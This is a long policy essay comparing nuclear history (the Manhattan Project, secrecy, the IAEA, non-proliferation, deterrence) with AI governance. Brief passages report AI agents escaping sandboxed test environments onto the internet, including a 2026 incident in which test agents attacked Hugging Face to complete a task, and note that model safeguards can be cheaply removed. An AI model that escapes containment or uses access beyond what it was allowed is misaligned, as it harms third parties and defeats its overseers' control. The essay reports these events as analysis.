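Katja Grace examined that story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. Szilard correctly predicted several important things, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign against publication was more successful until Joliot refused to join it. Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may not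 have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but the resulting committee doesn't seem to have caused the American project's later acceleration.

The historian Alex Wellerstein goes further in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), doubting that the date of the bomb would have changed much without the letter. He sees the British report of 1941 as the turning point. If he is right, Einstein, who later regretted signing the letter, had less reason to regret it. But Belfield's criticism still applies to the scientists as a group, because Frisch and Peierls also argued from the danger of a German bomb, and their memorandum did start a program.

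Wellerstein also thinks physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard in 1934. The patent described what would follow if a certain kind of nuclear reaction existed, and nobody had found one. Szilard wanted to begin his search with the wrong elements, and the patent contained many other errors. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". People remember Szilard because scientists discovered fission four years later, and they have forgotten others whose ideas depended on reactions that nobody ever found. His example shows that an early warning can be right when experts dismiss it, but it can't be used to identify which of today's warnings about AI are right.

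Once the government was committed to building the bomb, scientists had much less influence. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the physicists not to discuss it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to give Japan a fully informed chance to surrender before using the bomb. James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis that treats the scientists' efforts as a failure to influence those in power. Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in, but is not fully convinced that they must hold power themselves. Ord concludes that the scientists had some notable successes while "not obviously creating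 good effects overall".

Belfield advises AI researchers to use their influence early, by refusing to campaign for a race and being willing to leave one. The history supports acting early. In 1940 the government needed physicists to tell it whether a bomb was possible, but by 1945 it had the bomb and no longer needed that advice.

### What secrecy achieved

Soviet agents penetrated the Manhattan Project thoroughly. In 1944 the head of the Soviet program noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at the secret Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, supplied detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. Estimates quoted by Ord suggest that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

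Attempts at secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American names had vanished from the journals, and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project that accidentally included a sentence about a problem in running reactors. The government removed the sentence from the next printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned that the problem was important.

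But some secrets were kept, and one may have mattered a great deal. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons. Fermi found in 1940 that pure graphite would work, and after he lost his temper, Szilard's side persuaded him not to publish. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

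Joliot's refusal in 1939 is an example of what Ord and others call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can release something, the group least worried about the danger decides for everyone, even if most of the others would wait. Joliot's group thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to competitors. AI developers deciding whether to publish a dangerous model face much the same incentives. Ord recommends following a majority vote, as Fermi did, but this works only if everyone who could publish agrees to accept the result.

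Ord's main conclusion about AI, which he draws from the spying, is that researchers have to work on safety while they develop the technology. Some people have proposed instead that developers first make AI more powerful and leave most of the work on safety and control until just before it reaches general intelligence. This plan works only if the leader can pause at the end without losing the lead. Ord estimates that with security like that at Los Alamos, important ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. (A summary of the British report of July 1941 reached Moscow that September.) The rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

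This argument is weakest where it assumes that leaked ideas produce close rivals. The Soviets had detailed plans of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but didn't test one until August 1949, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors. AI developers need large numbers of specialized chips, so a leading developer might also keep its lead after a leak. Soviet recruiters also had an advantage that may not recur, since many of their agents were communists who believed they were helping a wartime ally. Ord acknowledges this but suspects that a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leakers.

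Other differences make Ord's conclusion stronger. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief who copied it would have the finished product rather than instructions for making one. Rivals can also stay close without theft. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that anyone can download many models that are only one generation behind the best.

Secrecy also weakened the bomb makers' own safety work. In 1942 Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. His colleagues correctly ruled this out, but no outside scientist reviewed their calculations. Ord compares this with a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. A secret AI project might likewise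 have to rely on its own staff to find their mistakes. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the first postwar years, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) similarly conclude that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role.

### Where AI differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many of their uses of the comparison don't require a close resemblance. Writers can use the history to introduce concepts, warn of failures, or make an ambitious proposal seem possible. This is a fair defense of Ord, who offers the bomb as a source of hints rather than a detailed guide. It doesn't defend the commission's proposal, because copying the Manhattan Project's methods to get its results does require the two cases to be alike in the ways that made those methods work.

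One important difference is that the US government owned the bomb and controlled the people and plants that made it, while private companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the Manhattan Project built a weapon the government owned, for a war Congress had declared, whereas the Genesis Mission bypasses Congress and leaves open how its private partners will profit.

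Gibbons considers the same difference by comparing who can make a catastrophic decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The heads of AI companies also make momentous choices almost alone when they release a model, although any harm comes later, through the people who use it. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. Gibbons therefore thinks the comparison strengthens the case for outside oversight of AI, because its leaders face weaker checks than a president does.

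Atomic bombs and AI models also differ in how closely their owners guard them. Armed forces lock up warheads and fit them with systems to prevent unauthorized use. AI companies want millions of people to use their models and earn money by distributing them, though they have sometimes limited or delayed a release. AI agents can also escape confinement without human help, which a warhead cannot do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed computing environment got onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their assigned task. Gibbons concludes that advanced AI looks much harder to control than warheads, and that if it is as dangerous as some experts claim, it deserves equally strict custody. Klyman and Piliero instead see the ease of copying software as a reason to concentrate on how states and companies behave, because nobody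 can lock the technology away.

The Manhattan Project also had a clearer goal than AI development has. By 1942 the physicists knew what they were trying to make, and a test would show whether they had made it. The British report had estimated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 and was about four times as powerful, which Ord considers close enough for planning. (The estimated cost of a uranium plant was too low by a factor of more than 40.) No one can give similar specifications for "advanced AI", because people disagree about what would count. The bomb makers also didn't have to solve anything like *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A government that spent as freely on AI as Groves did on the bomb might still not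 know whether it had finished, or whether its system was safe to use.

This uncertainty also makes it hard to decide which year of the bomb's history matches the present. If AI is where fission was in 1942, the remaining work is mostly engineering, and a large state project makes some sense. If it is closer to 1939, scientists still have time to agree on what not to publish. If an essential discovery is still missing, as fission was in 1934, a crash program or a secrecy campaign would lack a clear target.

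### If the government takes charge

Supporters of the comparison can reply that private control may be temporary. Fission research wasn't a state project at first either. As late as April 1940, when Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to address secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Within a few months a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission without government participation. Two years later, the Army took over. If AI begins to look decisive for national security, a government might take control of the leading companies just as quickly, and CSIS already proposes the Army as the organizer.

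A takeover would remove some of the differences, since an elected president would be responsible for the most dangerous systems and the state could impose the kind of custody Gibbons describes. But the government would start from a different position than in 1942, when no company was selling atomic bombs and the country was at war. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argues that it is already too late for governments to monopolize AI. Companies can also resist. Gibbons recounts that the Defense Department labeled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that courts found the label unlawful.

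Nationalizing the AI companies would not take back the models people have already downloaded, or settle what the project should build. It could also put AI researchers in the position of the physicists after 1942, who worked in secret for officials who did not want their advice on how to use the bomb.

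## Was the control of nuclear weapons a success that AI could copy?

People who want governments to control AI often take as their model the efforts in the decades after 1945 to control nuclear weapons that already existed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, as an example for AI. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate for UN secretary-general made a similar appeal in September 2026. Critics dispute two assumptions behind these proposals: that nuclear control worked, and that whatever made it work could be reproduced for AI.

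### The plan that failed

American officials began with a plan much more ambitious than inspections. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. A country would break the rules just by having such a plant, so nobody would have to work out its intentions. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

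The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and negotiate controls afterward. In December a UN commission endorsed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and no agreement followed.

CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* describes the American offer as "unprecedented and noble". Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz summarizes, conclude that the Soviets rejected it because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. These descriptions could both be accurate, since few countries have offered to give up such an advantage, and the plan would still have left the Americans knowing how to build a bomb while the Soviets did not. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a country behind in AI won't accept a treaty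 that freezes another country's lead. That seems right, though a fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

### Inspections, a treaty and deterrence

The system governments did build was more modest. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would get help with nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The IAEA opened in 1957 to supervise the exchange. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains, a country declares its nuclear material and shows the agency the design of its facilities, and inspectors then visit to check the declarations. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras.

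The inspectors also have definite quantities to look for. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the one-bomb amount.

Auditing declared material doesn't reveal what a country has hidden. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, when the government secretly pursued a bomb while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. A planned nuclear deal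 between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves the protocol out, although the agency's head called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

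The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made inspections compulsory for most of the world. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to build any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate toward disarmament.

To avoid attacking each other, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on deterrence by mutual assured destruction, not on any of this. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) explains that if each side has enough weapons that would survive a first strike, the attacker can expect devastating retaliation, so neither side attacks.

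### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) credits a "robust nonproliferation regime" with containing their spread. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that strategic doctrine and arms control stabilized the Cold War, and that AI needs the same.

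The forecasts from the 1960s are a weak guide to the counterfactual. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he gave his, and many countries that could build a bomb might never have wanted one. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarizes in Romanian, gives these reasons why countries abandoned or lost their programs:

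| Country | Main reason, according to the article |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | American pressure, including security guarantees and threats to end military aid |
| Libya | Long American and British pressure |
| Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes |
| Sweden, Switzerland | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | A turn to regional cooperation after the return of democracy |
| South Africa (had built six warheads) | The end of apartheid and new priorities |

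The entry for Iraq is too simple. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the secret program that inspectors missed ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. The listed reasons are also less separate from the treaty than the list suggests. A country can more easily give up a bomb if inspectors are checking that its neighbors have done so too, and a program costs more if a country has to hide it.

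Still, the article makes a good case that inspections and promises alone were not enough. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs because they were determined to and could withstand the pressure. The first three never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined and then left. If much of the system's success came from Washington and Moscow pressuring their allies and clients, an AI inspectorate would achieve little unless Washington and Beijing were willing to do the same.

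The treaty's critics also object that it preserves inequality, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. The five haven't disarmed. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes how the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed. But the inequality may also have made the treaty possible. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became feasible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A comparable agreement on AI might appeal to the United States and China for the same reason, but other countries might see it as a cartel.

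### Near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signaling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the captain apparently thought war might have begun and told his men to ready the torpedo. Most accounts credit Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, with calming him. These accounts come from what crew members recalled decades later, and they conflict about how close the captain came to firing. The same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it.

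On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, writes as though only human judgment that night prevented the end of recorded history. That probably overstates his role, because Petrov had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors could also have checked the ground radars.

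A *near miss*, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, can be evidence for either reading. Optimists can say that the system had several layers of protection and that one of them held each time. In November 1979, for example, American warning computers displayed a huge Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. Officers checked the display against satellite and radar data, as the system's designers intended, and found no sign of an attack. The 1962 case looks more like luck, because the Soviets had sent four submarines toward Cuba and Arkhipov could have been on any of them.

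### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

A long run without nuclear war is weak evidence because it is fairly likely under very different levels of danger. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 percent.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
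|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The last 81 years without nuclear war make a yearly risk of 5 percent hard to believe. But they favor a risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by only about two to one, and those two rates imply very different futures. People who think the system was safe and people who think the world was lucky can therefore both find the record unsurprising.

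The risk also varied, and much of it was probably concentrated in a few weeks of 1962 and 1983, so counting dangerous incidents instead of years might be more informative. If there were ten serious near misses, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35 percent if each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, and 90 percent if each had a 1 percent chance. Historians can improve the count as archives open, but they still have to estimate what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. A clean record is even weaker evidence about wars that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe a bad one.

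### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. By August 2025, when Hatz completed her review of the literature, the IAEA had become one of the most discussed nuclear models for AI. Supporters want an agency that would set standards, do technical research, inspect developers and help countries use AI safely.

The comparison is weakest on what inspectors would measure. They know roughly how much uranium-235 could make a bomb, but nobody knows a corresponding quantity for AI. They could count chips, but a count wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Critics in Hatz's review add that software changes quickly and can be almost anywhere, and that private companies do most of the work. Speed is also a problem, since about 16 years passed between Eisenhower's speech and a treaty in force.

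Other specialists think inspectors could overcome the difficulty. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification in 2023, believes the problem could become about as manageable as those arms inspectors have handled before, if they focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that governments can limit frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna called for checks on data centers that would show whether companies were training a model there, according to CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. Khanna wants a verifiable treaty with China that bans AI capable of improving itself without human training. The US and Chinese governments have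 so far agreed only to begin a dialogue on AI risks, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

Even good inspectors need somebody to act on what they find. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but can't punish it, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. An AI agency with the same powers could reveal that a country was training a forbidden model, which might be useful, but stopping the training would depend on other governments.

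### Are chips like uranium?

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make, so controlling these materials determines who can build a bomb. Frontier AI similarly needs enormous numbers of specialized chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Several proposals would therefore regulate AI by controlling access to chips. "Chips for Peace", which O'Keefe modeled in 2024 on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to countries that don't join. Belfield has proposed allowing only countries with adequate domestic rules to own powerful chips.

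In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made a detailed case for controlling AI through computing power. Hatz reports that they state two limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble detecting hidden ones. Also, once a developer releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can use the model without repeating the training, and nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to this. Sastry and colleagues therefore adopt the general strategy of controlling a scarce input, but not the details of how uranium is controlled.

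Physical and non-physical things also need different kinds of control, which is a theme of a RAND report comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Chips look more like uranium, and a released model more like encryption software. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. They also note that a country with a bomb still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, and export controls limit those too.

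Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), reject the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that developers need. If freely downloadable models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, countries will have little need for the restricted chips.

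This somewhat overstates how well nuclear controls worked. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear export controls mostly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can delay AI development too. The disagreement is about how long the delay would be and whether it would be enough. A year's delay would hardly matter for most uses of AI, because a slightly older model would do. But it could matter a great deal if only the newest models could cause a catastrophe and developers used the year to make them safer.

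### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction to AI in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The argument goes as follows:

1. A country that built superintelligence first might dominate all others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.
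2. Rival governments therefore have a strong reason to stop any country that gets close. They could secretly spoil its training runs or physically attack its data centers.
3. Every government knows this, so none dares to make an outright bid for a monopoly.
4. Governments can keep the standoff stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see something of what happens inside.

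Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before a rival finishes its AI project, which makes it more like Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor. A country expecting such a strike might abandon its project, but it might also hide it, spread it over many sites or speed it up.

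Timing is another difficulty. A government usually knows when somebody has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but it would have to guess how close a rival was to superintelligence. It could wait until it was too late to stop the rival, or act too early and perhaps start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The threat may also not be believable, since bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons could provoke the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Covert sabotage would be less risky but may not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

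Recent events in Iran also suggest that sabotage and openness interfere with each other. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, but military attacks prevented an inspection planned for the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the facility was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Libnanews. Governments that opened their data centers to rivals, as MAIM recommends, would give those rivals a list of targets. If the rivals attacked, they might then be unable to inspect whatever survived.

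### One Cold War, two games

Deterrence theorists describe such standoffs with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, and the choice of game can change the forecast. In the September 2026 column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies two games from Cold War strategy to AI.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish a betrayal in the next round, so cooperation can last. Kluth thinks this is how deterrence became stable in the Cold War. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Kluth connects this game with the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pictured two enemies holding matches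 in a room full of gasoline. Neither can believably threaten to strike a match, but each can raise the risk of a fire through provocation or miscalculation.

The United States and China may learn to restrain themselves if the AI race is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Kluth believes the race is more like Chicken, in which they may crash before they learn to, because AI is changing so fast and AI agents have already attacked other systems on their own. He would prefer a third game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit alone. The table ranks the outcomes for one side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

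| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken differ only in the last two rows. The AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma for someone who fears losing to China more than anything else, and President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" fits that view. It is Chicken for someone who thinks a race could end in human extinction. Cold War history can't show which view is right, because the disagreement is about what AI will do.

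Kluth's two scenarios also differ in more than the choice of game. The hopeful one, a Prisoner's Dilemma, has many rounds and no accidents, while the frightening one, Chicken, has a single round in which an accident could be catastrophic. Countries can play Chicken repeatedly too, and accidents can ruin cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so much of the gloomier forecast comes from the assumption that somebody will lose control. Kluth adds that none of these games works as a model if AI systems become players themselves.

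Writers also disagree about whether a close race is safer. Mallaby, in CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, draws on nuclear history to suggest that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilizing. The only atomic bombs used in war were dropped when one country had a monopoly, which is consistent with that view. But Stafford and colleagues found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous in a 2022 model that combined nuclear rivalry with patent races, as Hatz reports. The two views may apply to different stages, since equality can be reassuring once both sides have a weapon but dangerous while each still hopes to get it first.

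### How similar do the cases have to be?

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history, theory or institutions to draw lessons for AI. The 43 that she selected deal with four problems:

- the early years of a powerful new technology, including Szilard's secrecy campaign and the Baruch Plan
- international security, including races and deterrence
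- international institutions and agreements, including the IAEA and arms control treaties
- safety rules within a country, including the "affirmative safety" principle, under which developers must show that they have kept risks below a set level.

She concludes from cases like these that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. Concepts such as deterrence help people describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons as well as how it resembles them. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning against treaties that lock in one country's lead. International ownership of uranium was seriously considered in the 1940s, which makes equally radical options for AI easier to consider. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* similarly recommends drawing on the concepts of nuclear arms control.

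Her selection of works somewhat favors this conclusion. She left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging much with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so she was less likely to include people who dismiss the analogy in a few pages. Warnings also require more similarity between the two cases than she suggests. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if the cause of its failure, a rival's fear of permanent inferiority, is present again. It probably is, but that is a claim about similarity and needs to be checked.

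Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison is harmful because work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from practical standards for particular uses. They object that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one used across most of the economy, while the most important use of fission is a weapon. They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They admit that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they considered it an ambiguous and unproven idea. People who propose nuclear-style controls often have superintelligence in mind, so the two sides are partly arguing about different technologies. Rules for AI in bank lending and medical devices can follow existing regulatory models even if superintelligence needs much stricter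 controls.

The *Foreign Affairs* article takes a position between them. In Minval's version, it accepts nuclear history as a starting point but not a template, because the usual account overstates the nuclear system's success and hides how much harder AI would be to control.

### AI has had no Hiroshima

The article also argues that no event has yet turned fear of AI into political action as the atomic bombings of 1945 did for nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet. The incidents alarmed officials in Washington but caused no large-scale damage and had little to do with most people's lives. Several works in Hatz's review also list the lack of a shared sense of danger as an obstacle to an AI agency.

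The history after Hiroshima supports this argument less than it seems to. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* agrees that AI has had no such demonstration, but calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of the bombings. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had been through the Cuban missile crisis and had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

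A disaster may not be necessary either. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter, the cold and crop failures that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so scientists know about it only from models. If the worst harms from AI build up as indirectly, there may be no single event that convinces everyone, and governments that wait for one could wait too long.

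## Have societies held back dangerous technologies, and was it worth it?

Nuclear treaties mostly limited who could own a weapon that already existed. People who want to slow AI are asking developers not to build things they could build, and a common reply is that such restraint never works. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the passage into an age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz summarized the essay as arguing that the prize is so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. The journalist Karen Hao considers such talk a political choice that shuts down debate, according to Tech Policy Press.

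### Technologies that people left alone

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). She also reports that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Development can be slow even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

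*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) counts weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered as examples of restraint. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that armies got and forget the ones that were never built. But some of the unbuilt weapons were bad ideas, and a technology that would have failed anyway is not evidence of restraint. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who found gasoline engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were poor too.

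AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, looked for cases where people had a real incentive to go ahead. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. The group's biggest doubt is how much of the value any one actor could have collected. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no company can charge for it, and each actor's incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies can sell what they make, and governments expect military advantages from AI, so the pressure to go ahead is probably stronger than in any of the three cases.

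Grace's answer to the military point is that a race is only worth entering if the winner survives. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and anyone who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Without further danger, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that any building at all leads to a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 units. One player's average results are then:

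| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now the best choice is to match the rival, as in the Stag Hunt that Kluth would prefer for AI. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 percent.

Grace says the numbers are made up. Raising the harm from a catastrophe from 10 units to 1,000 would lower the 45 percent threshold to just under 1 percent, so even a small risk of extinction could make it foolish to build while the rival holds back. The 90 percent threshold would stay the same, because in this model holding back doesn't protect a player from a rival who builds. The game therefore supports an agreement much more than it supports stopping alone. It also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is questionable for AI.

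### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

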